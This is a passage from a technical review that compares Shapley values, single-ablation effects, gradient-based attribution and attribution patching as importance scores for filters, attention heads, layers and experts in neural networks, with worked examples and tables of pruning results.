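The Shapley value divides credit for the whole layer's performance among its filters, but someone pruning the layer needs to know how well the remaining filters will perform on their own. Suppose a layer has three filters. P and Q do the same job, so having either or both adds 60 points of accuracy. R separately adds 20 points. The Shapley values of P, Q and R are 30, 30 and 20, while their single-ablation effects are 0, 0 and 20.

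| Rule for choosing the next filter to remove | Points left with two filters | Points left with one filter |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest Shapley value | 60 (P and Q) | 60 (P) |
| Smallest single-ablation effect, measured once | 80 (P and R) | 20 (R) |
| Smallest single-ablation effect, measured again after each removal | 80 (P and R) | 60 (P) |

The Shapley ranking removes R first and loses 20 points, although removing either P or Q alone would have lost none. Single ablation correctly removes one of the duplicates, P or Q, first, but then removes the other as well. Repeating the ablation measurements after each removal avoids both mistakes, because P's effect rises from 0 to 60 once Q is gone. Recomputing the Shapley values after each removal would not have helped, since the first removal was already wrong.

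The Shapley ranking can also fail as badly as single ablation does here. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) shows how on a toy dataset with clusters of similar training examples, where examples in larger clusters have smaller Shapley values. Similarly, if ten filters did P's job, each would have a Shapley value of 6. All ten would be removed before R, and the layer would drop from 80 points to 20.

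*MinShap* (2026) describes a related problem with input features. In its example, the second of three features depends on the first, the third depends on the second, and only the third directly affects the outcome. The first two add nothing once the third is known, but they still have positive Shapley values. Someone who wants the smallest sufficient set of features would keep only the third.

More generally, n Shapley values can't contain all the information in 2ⁿ coalition values. In *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a family of three-player games in which every Shapley value is zero, whatever the three pairs of players are worth. In one such game the pairs are worth 10, 20 and 30, but the Shapley values don't show which pair is worth the most.

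Tian and colleagues study how to select training data, and trace many failures to averaging over test inputs. Two training examples can have the same average value even though one helps with cats and the other with dogs. The averages don't show that these two complement each other, while two cat examples would partly duplicate each other. They instead compute Shapley values for each test input separately and choose a set of examples that covers many inputs, giving progressively less credit for further help on an input the set already handles. One could try the same with filters.

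Tian and colleagues cite a result that the m players with the highest Shapley values form the best set of size m if performance depends only on a sum of fixed weights, one per player, and never falls as the sum rises. Some layers may come close to meeting this condition, which would help explain why Shapley rankings do well in many removal tests despite the counterexamples.

### Measuring again during pruning

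Recent pruning results suggest that the choice of when to measure importance can matter more than the choice of score. In *C-SWAP*, Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025) removed units without fine-tuning from three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which processes images with attention heads. They plotted accuracy against the share of parameters removed and measured the area under the curve, where a larger area is better.

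| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Average of four networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 25.0 | 30.8 | 27.4 |
| Conductance | 61.5 | 22.4 | 39.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 65.5 | 22.4 | 39.9 |
| Internal influence | 55.2 | 29.1 | 40.3 |
| Single ablation, measured once | 49.5 | 42.3 | 39.7 |
| Single ablation, measured during pruning | 72.1 | 80.3 | 67.5 |

Internal influence is another score based on integrated gradients, applied to the activations of a layer. The method in the last row works backward from the output, ablating each unit in turn and testing whether the probability of the correct class changes significantly for any class of images. It restores a unit only if the unit proves beneficial, so it measures the units it tests afterward in the remaining network.

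On average, the gradient scores and one-time single ablation performed about equally well. On ResNet-50, conductance and integrated gradients did worse than a random order, so their good results on ResNet-18 don't generalize. The method that measures importance during pruning did far better on every network. The timing of the measurement may not explain the whole gap, because this method also decides class by class which units to protect. Bauvin and colleagues did not include Shapley values, so their results don't show whether a Shapley ranking computed once would come closer to this method's performance.

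One-time Shapley rankings are still used. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) estimates them for the layers of language models and then removes the lowest-ranked layers. Its estimates rely on a small network that predicts how well the model performs with any given set of layers removed.

### Predicting the effect of new ablations

Predicting the damage from removing an arbitrary set of components is a stricter test of an importance score than finding one good set to prune. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) built a score for this purpose, called COAR, in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. They ablated many random sets of components by setting their weights to zero. For each image, they recorded the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. They then fitted a linear model that predicts the margin by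 adding up one number, the importance score, for each intact component.

All the random sets of ablated components for a network have the same size. A component's COAR score therefore reflects, apart from a constant shared by all components, how much higher the margin is on average when the component is kept than when it is ablated. For ResNet-50, Shah and colleagues ablated 5% of the 22,720 filters at a time, so the score measures how much a filter contributes to the margin when 95% of the filters are intact.

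Shah and colleagues tested the scores by ablating new random sets of components and correlating the predicted margins with the actual ones. On ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.65 for COAR and 0.34 for single ablation, the next-best score. A gradient estimate of the single-ablation effect did worse than single ablation. Conductance and internal influence had low correlations in all three networks tested, two convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

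COAR has an advantage in this test because it was fitted to the same kind of ablations. With enough data, no other additive score could predict their effects better, so COAR's correlation of 0.65 is roughly the highest such a score could reach here. COAR explains about 42% of the variance between ablations, while single ablation explains about 12%. Much of the rest presumably comes from interactions between components, which a sum of separate scores cannot capture.

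Conductance had a further disadvantage because it measures changes from a baseline image, whereas the test sets weights to zero. Its poor result also fits the suspicion that it underrates filters in wide layers, but confirming that would require a test within single layers.

Shah and colleagues did not test Shapley values. In a network that collapses as quickly as Inception-v3 when filters are removed, Shapley values would probably resemble the COAR scores more than the single-ablation effects, since Shapley values and COAR scores would both depend on coalitions with a small share of the filters missing, but someone would have to check.

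COAR scores also remain somewhat predictive for larger ablations than those used to fit them. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.74 when the new sets contained 10% of the filters, as in the fitting data, and 0.68 when they contained 15%. The scores can guide targeted removals too. Ablating eight filters of ResNet-50 chosen using the scores cut its accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% without reducing its overall accuracy. But COAR needs more computation than single ablation. For ResNet-50, it used 100,000 ablated versions of the network, more than four times as many as single ablation needs.

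### When the network is retrained

All these tests leave the remaining weights unchanged. Ancona and colleagues chose settings with little data because the differences between rankings shrink with more fine-tuning data. Feng, Tao and Wang (2024) asked in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* whether the damage right after removal predicts accuracy after retraining at all.

In a small digit classifier with 10 filters per layer, they removed every possible set of five filters from a layer and retrained each resulting network. Kendall's coefficient between the loss before retraining and the accuracy afterward was between −0.51 and −0.60, depending on the layer. This means that in at least three quarters of the pairs compared, the network with the lower loss before retraining was more accurate afterward. For larger networks they sampled random removals of filters, and the coefficient was near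 zero (0.02 for ResNet-56 and 0.01 for VGG-19). In VGG-19, 71% of the sampled removals led to a better final accuracy than the removal that had done the least initial damage.

This result may partly reflect the sampling. Randomly removing half of the filters throughout a large network probably stops it working in nearly every case, and differences in loss between broken networks may mean little. The result could differ for carefully chosen removals that leave the network working. Feng and colleagues themselves note that scores derived from the expected damage still beat weight size when no retraining follows.

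*TopoSHAP* (2026) compares Shapley values with and without retraining in networks for graph-like data. The players are six rules that determine which parts of the data exchange information. In each of twelve settings, the researchers trained a separate network for each of the 64 subsets of rules. The Shapley values from these networks had a correlation of only 0.23 with those from switching rules off in a single trained network. Part of the disagreement comes from using different data and metrics, since the correlation rose to 0.32 when the single network was also scored by accuracy. On five held-out settings, the researchers also removed one rule at a time, judging each removal by the performance of the separately trained networks. The resulting candidate sets of rules included the best of all the subsets in four of the five settings.

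## Shapley values and gradient scores for transformer heads and layers

Most comparisons between Shapley values and gradient scores have been made on image classifiers. Researchers have computed Shapley values for attention heads, layers and experts in language models, but many of these calculations leave out most coalitions, and some use none.

### Switching off heads in a multilingual model

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, looked for attention heads that hurt a multilingual model's performance in particular languages. They fine-tuned XLM-R Base, a 2019 model with 144 heads, on English only. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and they tested the model in 15 languages.

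A gate multiplies each head's output by 1 if the head is in the coalition and by 0 if it isn't. The value function v(S) is the accuracy on 512 examples in the target language, minus the accuracy with every gate at 0. The alternative, a gradient score from 2019, is the absolute value of the loss's derivative with respect to the gate. By the chain rule, this derivative equals the head's output times the loss's gradient with respect to that output, so the score is the Taylor score applied to heads.

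Held and Yang sampled random removal orders with truncation and a bandit rule, as Ghorbani and Zou had done, but changed both shortcuts. They cut off each order once fewer than half of the heads remained, regardless of accuracy, to deliberately weight the estimates toward a mostly intact network. Their confidence interval has the same form as Ghorbani and Zou's, with slightly larger constants. They stopped sampling a head once its whole interval was above zero, because the head was then unlikely to be harmful. At the end they pruned the heads whose whole interval was below zero.

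This rule is good at sorting heads by sign but less good at ranking them. The second term of the interval alone is 10.2/t after t samples, so a head worth one percentage point needs more than 1,000 samples before its interval can exclude zero. At that point the interval still reaches almost to zero, so its half-width is nearly as large as the estimate. The bounds are pessimistic, and three separate runs identified the same harmful heads, but the order of the helpful heads is less certain.

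For the comparison, Held and Yang removed equally many heads by each method. The averages over the 15 languages are:

| Heads removed | Accuracy, heads chosen for each language | Accuracy, heads chosen on English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| Random | 70.1% | 69.9% |
| Lowest gradient scores | 74.1% | 74.0% |
| Negative Shapley values | 75.2% | 75.2% |

The Shapley values did better, but this is weak evidence about the ranking as a whole. The method removed only four to nine heads per language, and removing the four heads chosen on English data gave the same average gain as removing the heads chosen separately for each language. Held and Yang think that much of this gain comes from a single head, the fifth in layer six, which is among the two most harmful heads in every language except Swahili. So the comparison depends heavily on whether a score ranks that head near the bottom.

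An unsigned gradient score can't be expected to identify heads that lower accuracy. In Chinese part-of-speech tagging, removing the 18 heads with negative Shapley values raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%, and removing 18 random heads raised it to 55.3%. Removing the 18 heads with the lowest gradient scores lowered it slightly, to 48.9%, probably because those heads hardly mattered. The obvious next test would be to keep the derivative's sign, which takes no extra computation. Held and Yang note that any signed score would fit their pruning method, but they tried only the unsigned gradient score. Their results therefore don't show how much of the Shapley values' advantage comes from averaging over coalitions and how much comes from having a sign.

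They also removed heads one at a time until few were left. The Shapley ranking beat the gradient ranking by an average of just 0.6 points across all stages. The gap was widest, at 12.2 points, with 44% of the heads left. The gradient ranking was ahead with fewer than 20% left, though by then neither network did much better than chance.

Computing the Shapley values took about 3.3 × 10¹⁶ floating-point operations, 100 times as many as the gradient scores, which took about 3.3 × 10¹⁴. The Shapley calculation ran for several days on a single graphics card.

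### Grammar in BERT and RoBERTa

In *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, Fekete and Bjerva (2024) applied the same method to two English models from 2018 and 2019, each with 144 heads. They trained small add-on modules so the models could tell which of two sentences was grammatical. Then they computed a separate set of head values for each of 67 constructions, such as subject-verb agreement, and grouped constructions with similar values into ten clusters. Six of the clusters largely matched between the two models.

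The clusters were tested by removing the ten most valuable heads for one construction and measuring the damage to other constructions. In three of BERT's six matching clusters, the damage was significantly greater inside the cluster than outside it. Of 125 random clusters, only two showed such a difference. The values evidently contain some information about which heads handle which constructions.

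Fekete and Bjerva stopped sampling each head once its sign was clear, so the estimates are roughest for the heads with the largest effects, which are the ones this test removes. They also computed the values from only 100 sentence pairs per construction. They concede that truncation may affect accuracy, and that zeroing a head puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. They computed no gradient scores, so we don't know whether such scores, which take a hundredth of the computation, would have found the same clusters.

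### Removing at most four layers

Whole layers are few enough that estimates might cover the coalitions better. In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) estimated Shapley values for the layers of Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, using accuracy on six sets of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. They treated the two layers in each block, an attention layer and a layer that processes each word separately, as separate players. They ablated a layer by passing its input on unchanged.

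Llama 3 8B has 64 such layers and therefore about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ coalitions. Zhang and colleagues removed at most four layers at once, and only neighboring ones, which leaves about 250 coalitions. A few early layers dominated the results, with the top three accounting for 29% of the total value in Llama 3 8B and about 37% in each of the larger models. Single ablations were consistent with this. Removing one of the three dominant layers of Llama 3 8B lowered accuracy by 29.3 points on average, compared with 1.6 points for any other layer.

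The truncation inflates the values. The Shapley average gives equal weight to every possible number of missing layers. With 64 layers, the cases with at most four missing, counting the layer being scored, make up 4/64 of that weight. If a layer contributed nothing in all the other cases, its true Shapley value would be 1/16 of the truncated average, or 1/40 for the 160 layers of Llama 3 70B.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the overestimate but say the relative order of the values remains accurate. They don't test this. The order would be preserved if every layer contributed nothing in the omitted coalitions, because truncation would then multiply all values by the same factor. Ghorbani and Zou could reasonably assume something close to this, since they stopped following each removal order once the network no longer worked. Zhang and colleagues instead use a fixed number of layers as the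 cutoff. Of the 61 possible runs of four neighboring layers in Llama 3 8B, 57 contain none of the dominant three, and removing four ordinary layers would lower performance by about 6 points if their effects simply added up. So the model usually still works when the measurements stop, and most of its performance is lost in the unmeasured coalitions.

Layers' contributions also appear to change a lot as other layers are removed. The effects of ablating each layer alone in Llama 3 8B add up to roughly 185 points, while even a perfect model would score only about 62 points above chance on these questions. Many layers must therefore get credit for the same points, so their contributions must shrink as other layers are removed, though not necessarily at the same rate.

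### How truncation can reverse a ranking

Consider a network of 64 components, including four kinds:

- a loner, which adds 3 points to any coalition
- a chain of five components that add 10 points together, but only if all five are present
- a pair of duplicates, either of which supplies 10 points
- a set of five duplicates, any one of which supplies 20 points

The values follow from counting. If m of the other 63 components are missing at random, the chance that a given four are all among them is C(m, 4)/C(63, 4), where C(m, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from m. Averaging such chances over the permitted values of m gives:

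| Component | Single ablation | At most 4 removed | At most half removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the chain | 10 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 2 |
| Loner | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One of two duplicates | 0 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| One of five duplicates | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 4 |

Both truncated versions rank the chain first and the duplicates last. Their rank correlation with the Shapley values over these four kinds is −0.8. Truncating at half the components, as Held and Yang did, brings the sizes closer to the Shapley values but doesn't change the order here.

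Truncation thus favors components that need many partners and penalizes those with substitutes. In Owen's integral, it keeps only the part near t = 1, which corresponds to single ablation. A gradient score that estimated single-ablation effects perfectly would therefore agree closely with either truncated column. A researcher who used the truncated values as a reference would conclude that the score treats redundant components fairly, although the full Shapley values would show that it does not.

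Removing only neighboring layers together makes the problem worse. Two duplicate layers more than three layers apart are never removed together, so each gets a value of zero, however much the pair contributes. The resulting reference is especially biased against layers that duplicate distant ones.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* that coalitions with very few layers are better omitted because they distort the Shapley value. If only the first and last of eight layers are left, for example, the last one receives input that has skipped the processing in between, so its behavior is poor evidence of its normal role. Their method computes exact Shapley values within a window of neighboring layers and keeps every layer outside the window intact. With a five-layer window, this takes at most 512 evaluations for the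 32 layers of LLaMA-7B (2023).

They used the values to decide how many weights to remove from each layer. With 70% of LLaMA-7B's weights removed, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 15.1, compared with 18.4 when every layer lost the same share. This result is useful, but it doesn't show that windowed values work better than full Shapley values or single ablations, which would need only 33 evaluations.

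Held and Yang offer more direct evidence for leaving out small coalitions. Their truncated values beat plain sampled Shapley values by 1.6 points on average during step-by-step pruning, and by 15.1 points with 44% of the heads left, just past the point where their sampling stopped. Even the gradient score did better than the plain Shapley estimates. But Held and Yang changed the truncation and the bandit rule together, so the plain estimates may have done worse because they were noisier.

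Sun and colleagues' argument is reasonable for someone who plans to prune lightly. But it amounts to choosing a different reference score, and calling the result a Shapley value hides that choice. With the 12 blocks of GPT-2 small as players, someone could measure every coalition once, compute the values for every possible cutoff, and see at which cutoff the ranking begins to change. On larger models, even reporting the ranking at two or three cutoffs would help.

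### Experts, routing counts and pairs of heads

The most faithful Shapley values for a large language model are probably those that Dixit and colleagues computed in 2025 for Mixtral's 256 experts. They sampled 1,000 complete orderings without truncation, so their estimates are statistically unbiased. The calculation took almost nine days on one graphics card.

One expert in the second layer stood out in arithmetic, language identification and factual recall. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16%, while removing the other seven experts in its layer had little effect. Zhang and colleagues also list Mixtral's second expert layer among its dominant layers, although their text names the fourth instead. Truncated and complete values can therefore agree about an extreme case.

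Dixit and colleagues then used the arithmetic values to remove experts and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14%, and removing a single top-ranked expert lowered it by about as much. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. The order in the middle of the ranking is less certain because the tests were small. Each language had 15 sentences, so one mistake changes accuracy by 6.7 points, while the average expert contributes less than 0.4 points.

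*SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) scores experts without ablation. It defines the value of a set of experts as the number of times the router, the part of the model that picks experts for each word, selects exactly that set on a sample of text. It estimates the set's value without one of its experts from how often the remaining experts appear in other sets, then scales this estimate down so that no expert's contribution is negative. The scores may be useful for pruning, since models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed competitive after losing 20% or 40% of their experts. But because the scores are based only on the router's selections, they can't identify a harmful expert that the router selects often. Zhang also states that they are not meant to recover exact Shapley values.

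*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) applies the pairwise formula and entropy-based value function described earlier to all 704 attention heads of TinyLlama, using 500 examples. A head's score is its own entropy plus half the information it shares with each other head in its layer. The most important heads by this measure are in layers 8 to 16 of the model's 22.

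The approximation error in TinyLlama is unknown, but we can calculate it for the first layer of BERT. Almost every pair of heads there shares 6.215 nats of information. This is the natural logarithm of 500, the highest entropy that 500 examples can produce, so it reflects the sample size. Every group of heads in the layer has nearly this entropy, so the exact Shapley value of each of the 12 heads is 6.215/12, or about 0.5. The pairwise formula gives each head 6.215 + 11 · 6.215/2, or about 40.

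Part of the error comes from a reversed sign. Bouchaffra's general starting formula would subtract shared information, but the score adds it, so a head scores higher for duplicating others. The score also omits groups larger than pairs, which matters because the one triple reported for GPT-2 has a term of −5.4, about as large as the pair terms. Removing 20% of GPT-2's heads by score still gave a lower perplexity than removing them at random (33.4 against about 38). At removal rates below about 12%, random choice was sometimes better.

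### Direct comparisons with gradient scores

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a rank correlation between Shapley values from ablated coalitions and gradient scores for the heads, layers or experts of a language model, even though Held and Yang had both scores for all 144 heads in 15 languages. They report rank correlations between the Shapley values of different languages, which are high except for Swahili, but not between Shapley values and gradient scores.

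Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) seem to come close in *DFAMS*. Their system uses the activations of selected neurons in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models to direct questions to the right database. To select the neurons, they compared Shapley values, activations and gradients, and they list all three for five layers. The last column shows how accurately the system chose a database using each layer.

| Layer | Activation | Gradient (millionths) | "Shapley value" | Accuracy |
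|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 7.53 | 0.671 | 0.377 | 72.7% |
| 27 | −10.19 | 1.030 | 1.190 | 72.5% |
| 4 | 3.13 | 0.662 | 0.136 | 56.6% |
| 3 | 3.89 | 0.615 | 0.134 | 46.2% |
| 15 | 4.36 | 0.635 | 0.074 | 27.8% |

The rank correlation between the Shapley and gradient columns is 0.9. However, Yang and colleagues ran no coalitions. Their formula starts with the gradient times the neuron's value and adds corrections from second derivatives:

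φⱼ = −gⱼθⱼ − ½ωⱼⱼHⱼⱼθⱼ² − ½θⱼ · Σ over k ≠ j of ωⱼₖHⱼₖθₖ

Here θⱼ is the neuron's value, g the gradient, H the matrix of second derivatives, and ω a set of weights. The formula would give exact Shapley values if the loss were quadratic and the weights were right, as in the four-unit network. In a real language model the error is unknown. Both columns are built from the same gradients, so their agreement can't show that gradients track Shapley values.

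Yang and colleagues conclude that their Shapley values follow accuracy more closely than gradients do. The rank correlation with accuracy is 0.9 for Shapley values and 0.8 for gradients, and the difference comes only from the order of layers 3 and 15. The accuracy column measures how much information a layer carries about the right database, not the harm done by removing the layer.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) come nearest to a direct comparison in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They studied features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Their autoencoder had 32,768 features for one layer of GPT-2 small. They trained a small classifier on 116 of these features to tell positive from negative film reviews, and scored the features with SHAP, integrated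 gradients and gradient times activation.

Rank correlations between the three methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. The two gradient methods agreed strongly with each other but only moderately with SHAP. For a second, linear classifier, all three methods gave identical scores, as they must when there are no interactions.

The players in this game are the features fed to the added classifier, and v(S) is that classifier's output. GPT-2 never runs with a coalition of features missing, so the SHAP values explain the classifier and may not apply to the language model. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether they do by changing each feature inside GPT-2 and measuring how much the model's preference between the words "wonderful" and "awful" shifted. The size of the shift had a rank correlation of 0.28 with both SHAP and integrated gradients, and 0.20 with gradient times activation. None of the three methods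 reliably predicted the direction of the shift.

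## Attribution patching compared with single ablations in large language models

For a model with thousands of components, researchers usually use the single-ablation effect as the reference score, because Shapley values would require too many runs. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, has 5,120 attention heads. Ablating each head once takes 5,121 runs per prompt, including one with no ablation, and a Shapley estimate takes about that many for each ordering it samples.

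Attribution patching scores can agree with single ablations and still differ from Shapley values, because single ablation misjudges duplicate heads. Activation patching can score these heads too low or too high, depending on the direction of the replacement. Inserting a head's output from a corrupted prompt into a run on the intact prompt measures what the model loses without that head. Inserting the intact output into a corrupted run measures roughly what the head can restore on its own. If either of two heads could supply the answer, both would score zero in the first version and get full credit in the second. The Shapley value would give each head half the credit.

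### Why three measures of agreement can differ

In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching on every attention head in Llama-3.1-70B. The model read sequences of words that followed an abstract pattern, such as AAABAAA, and had to supply the next word. To measure a head's effect with activation patching, they scrambled the pattern in the prompt, inserted the head's average output from intact prompts, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Attribution patching estimated the same quantity from gradients.

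The two scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.983 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.60. They shared 95% of their top 20 heads, 90% of their top 50 and 91% of their top 150.

These results are compatible if a few heads have large effects and most have almost none. Pearson's coefficient depends on the sizes of the effects, so it mostly reflects the few large ones. The thousands of heads with tiny effects dominate Spearman's coefficient because it treats all ranks alike. The overlap of the top 20 excludes those heads.

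For example, suppose that 100 of the 5,120 heads have effects close to 0.1, while the effects of the others are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.001. Suppose also that gradient scores estimate each effect with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.0015. This error is negligible for the 100 important heads but larger than most of the other effects. Pearson's coefficient is 0.99 and the 100 important heads have the highest scores, but Spearman's coefficient is only 0.56.

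In Llama-3.1-70B, attribution patching and single ablations agreed on the order of the less important heads much more than chance would produce. If the two scores had agreed perfectly on the top 150 heads and ordered the other 4,970 at random, Spearman's coefficient would have been about 0.09. The actual coefficient was 0.60, which implies a rank correlation of about 0.56 among those 4,970 heads.

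*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different method, which traces the output back through the model layer by layer. The method's scores had a rank correlation of 0.39 with causal effects across 1,024 heads. About 900 of these heads had negligible effects, so slight noise was enough to reorder them.

A high overlap at the top is enough for choosing a few heads to study, but Pinier and colleagues also used more of the ranking. In 16 other models, they ranked the heads by attribution patching without checking the overlap again, then removed them in order. Averaged over all 17 models, removing heads in ranked order reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did, by a maximum of 42.6 percentage points when 12.5% of the heads were removed. The ranking clearly carries information about importance. In Llama-3.1-70B, however, 12.5% would be 640 heads, far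 more than the 150 for which they had checked the overlap. Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that the complete rankings are not interchangeable and that a check on one model may not hold for others.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of robot-control models, supports this caution. It compared the two kinds of patching layer by layer. In GR00T N1.7, the Pearson correlation was 0.946 and the Spearman correlation was 0.972. Agreement was poorer in π0.5, where the Spearman correlation was about 2.5 times as high in one comparison as in another, while the Pearson correlation hardly differed. In the comparison with the higher Spearman correlation, attribution patching ordered the layers better without getting the sizes of their effects right.

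### Three causes of error

Zhang and Wang tested attribution patching on models released between 2019 and 2024, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Kendall's coefficient between the head rankings from attribution patching and activation patching ranged from 0.35 in Pythia-410M to 0.72 in Gemma-2-2B, so the two methods ordered 68% to 86% of head pairs the same way.

One cause of error in attribution patching is a saturated softmax. An attention head uses the softmax function to turn its scores for the words in a prompt into weights that add up to 1. If one word has nearly all the weight, a small change in its score makes almost no difference, so the gradient is close to zero. A large change can still shift the weight to other words.

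Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two words, and the first word's score exceeds the second's by 6, giving the first word a weight of 0.998. If patching changes the difference from 6 to −6, the weight falls by 0.995, but the gradient estimate of the fall is only 0.03. AtP*, a 2024 modification of attribution patching, avoids this error by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for later steps.

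GIM (2025) addresses a related problem. When one word loses attention, the softmax shifts its weight to other words. If those words carry similar information, the head's output hardly changes, so both single ablation and the gradient underestimate the importance of whatever produced the first word's attention score. GIM changes the gradient calculation to remove this compensation.

Effects of opposite sign can also cancel. Suppose a head adds 5 units to the metric directly but subtracts 4 through a later head, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the second path by a quarter, the two paths cancel exactly and the head scores zero. AtP* repeats the backward pass several times, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting scores, so the two paths can't cancel in every pass. However, a head whose effects really do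 cancel may also get a high score.

The remaining cause is curvature, a change in the metric's slope between the two activations. A saturated softmax is an extreme case. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of a neuron's own activation function, and that the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for only the activation function's curvature produced errors of more than 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

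Curvature also affects some kinds of component more than others. Attribution patching's typical error was 4% to 7% for attention heads and 4% to 6% for neurons patched after their activation function. It was 33% to 35% for neurons patched before that function and, in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 46% for whole feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. A single ranking of heads and layers would therefore mix fairly accurate estimates with poor ones.

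In a comparison over the heads of Pythia-410M, AtP* reduced the average error from 4.4% to 2.9%, and GIM reduced it to 2.6%. Zhang and Wang had to rebuild AtP* from its published description, and their account of how it treats cancellation differs from that description, so the 2.9% figure may not reflect the original method. GIM did much worse on the five heads with the largest effects, where it was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

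Those results are weak evidence against GIM, because GIM is meant to correct an error that single ablation shares. With single ablation as the reference, GIM scores worse when it succeeds in correcting that error. Shapley values would be a fairer reference, but Zhang and Wang did not compute them.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang's own remedy estimates the curvature and adds it to the score. If δ is the change in a component's activation, g the gradient of the metric and H the matrix of its second derivatives, the corrected estimate is

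g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The first term is attribution patching. The matrix H would be far too large to store, but the formula needs only its product with δ. A first backward pass gives g, and a second one differentiates g · δ to give Hδ. In practice this takes just under three times as long as attribution patching.

The correction is exact if the metric is quadratic, as in the four-unit network. Otherwise, its error grows roughly with the cube of the change. In the softmax example, the corrected estimate is a fall of 0.21, still far short of 0.995. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the change into several steps and recompute both derivatives at each one. With five steps, the estimated fall in the example is 0.991.

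The table shows their results for three tasks. In the indirect-object task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the greater-than task, it has to give a war an end date later than its start date. In the third task, it has to complete factual statements. Each error is an average over the five heads with the largest true effects, given as a percentage of the range of true effects.

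| Model and task | Kendall's coefficient, uncorrected | Error, uncorrected | Error, one step | Error, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.57 | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 0.69 | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 0.35 | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Pythia-410M, greater-than | 0.58 | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 0.65 | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
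| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 0.72 | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 0.41 | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |

On the factual task in Gemma-2-2B, attribution patching had the best ranking in the table but also the largest uncorrected error, so a good ranking again did not guarantee accurate score sizes. The one-step correction usually helped, but it more than doubled the error on the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M because the activations changed so much.

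The one-step correction hardly affected the overall rankings, changing Kendall's coefficient by no more than 0.015, but it did move some heads near the top. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small had a true effect of 0.765 on the indirect-object task, the seventh largest. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174, too low by a factor of 4.4, and ranked the head 27th. The correction recovered about two fifths of the missing effect, raising the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. This increased the overlap with the true top 20 from 95% to 100%.

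Curvature probably doesn't explain all of the remaining error. Integrating the gradient along a single head's path from one activation to the other should give an estimate that approaches the exact effect as the number of steps grows. But on the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang report an error of 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. A mismatch between how they computed the estimates and the reference may be responsible.

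For one head, the five-step version takes five forward and ten backward passes, whereas a single forward pass would measure the effect exactly. The five-step version therefore saves time only if many heads can share the same passes.

Sharing passes can change what the score measures. In an appendix, Zhang and Wang describe computing one Hessian-vector product for all heads together and reading each head's correction from it. If each head's output were a single number, the corrected score of head i would be

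gᵢδᵢ + ½ δᵢ · Σ over all j of Hᵢⱼδⱼ

As in the four-unit network, head i receives half of each of its interactions, so for a quadratic metric the score equals the head's Shapley value in the game of exchanging outputs between the two prompts, not its single-ablation effect. A real model is unlikely to be close to quadratic when every head changes at once, but the score takes only two backward passes and would be worth comparing with sampled Shapley values.

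One of the methods in Zhang and colleagues' October 2026 follow-up removes the interactions by multiplying each head's change by a random sign before computing the product, then multiplying that head's entry in the result by the same sign. Over many draws, the interactions average out, leaving only the head's own curvature. With few draws, strong interactions make the estimate noisy.

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to flag estimates that may be wrong. They divide its size by the size of the original estimate, so a ratio near 1 means curvature could cancel or double the score. For head 11 in layer 4, the ratio was 1.32. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the heads and neurons whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large. Computing the ratio takes the same extra backward pass as the one-step correction,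 so the ratio is mainly useful for deciding which components to measure exactly.

### Correcting estimates with exact measurements

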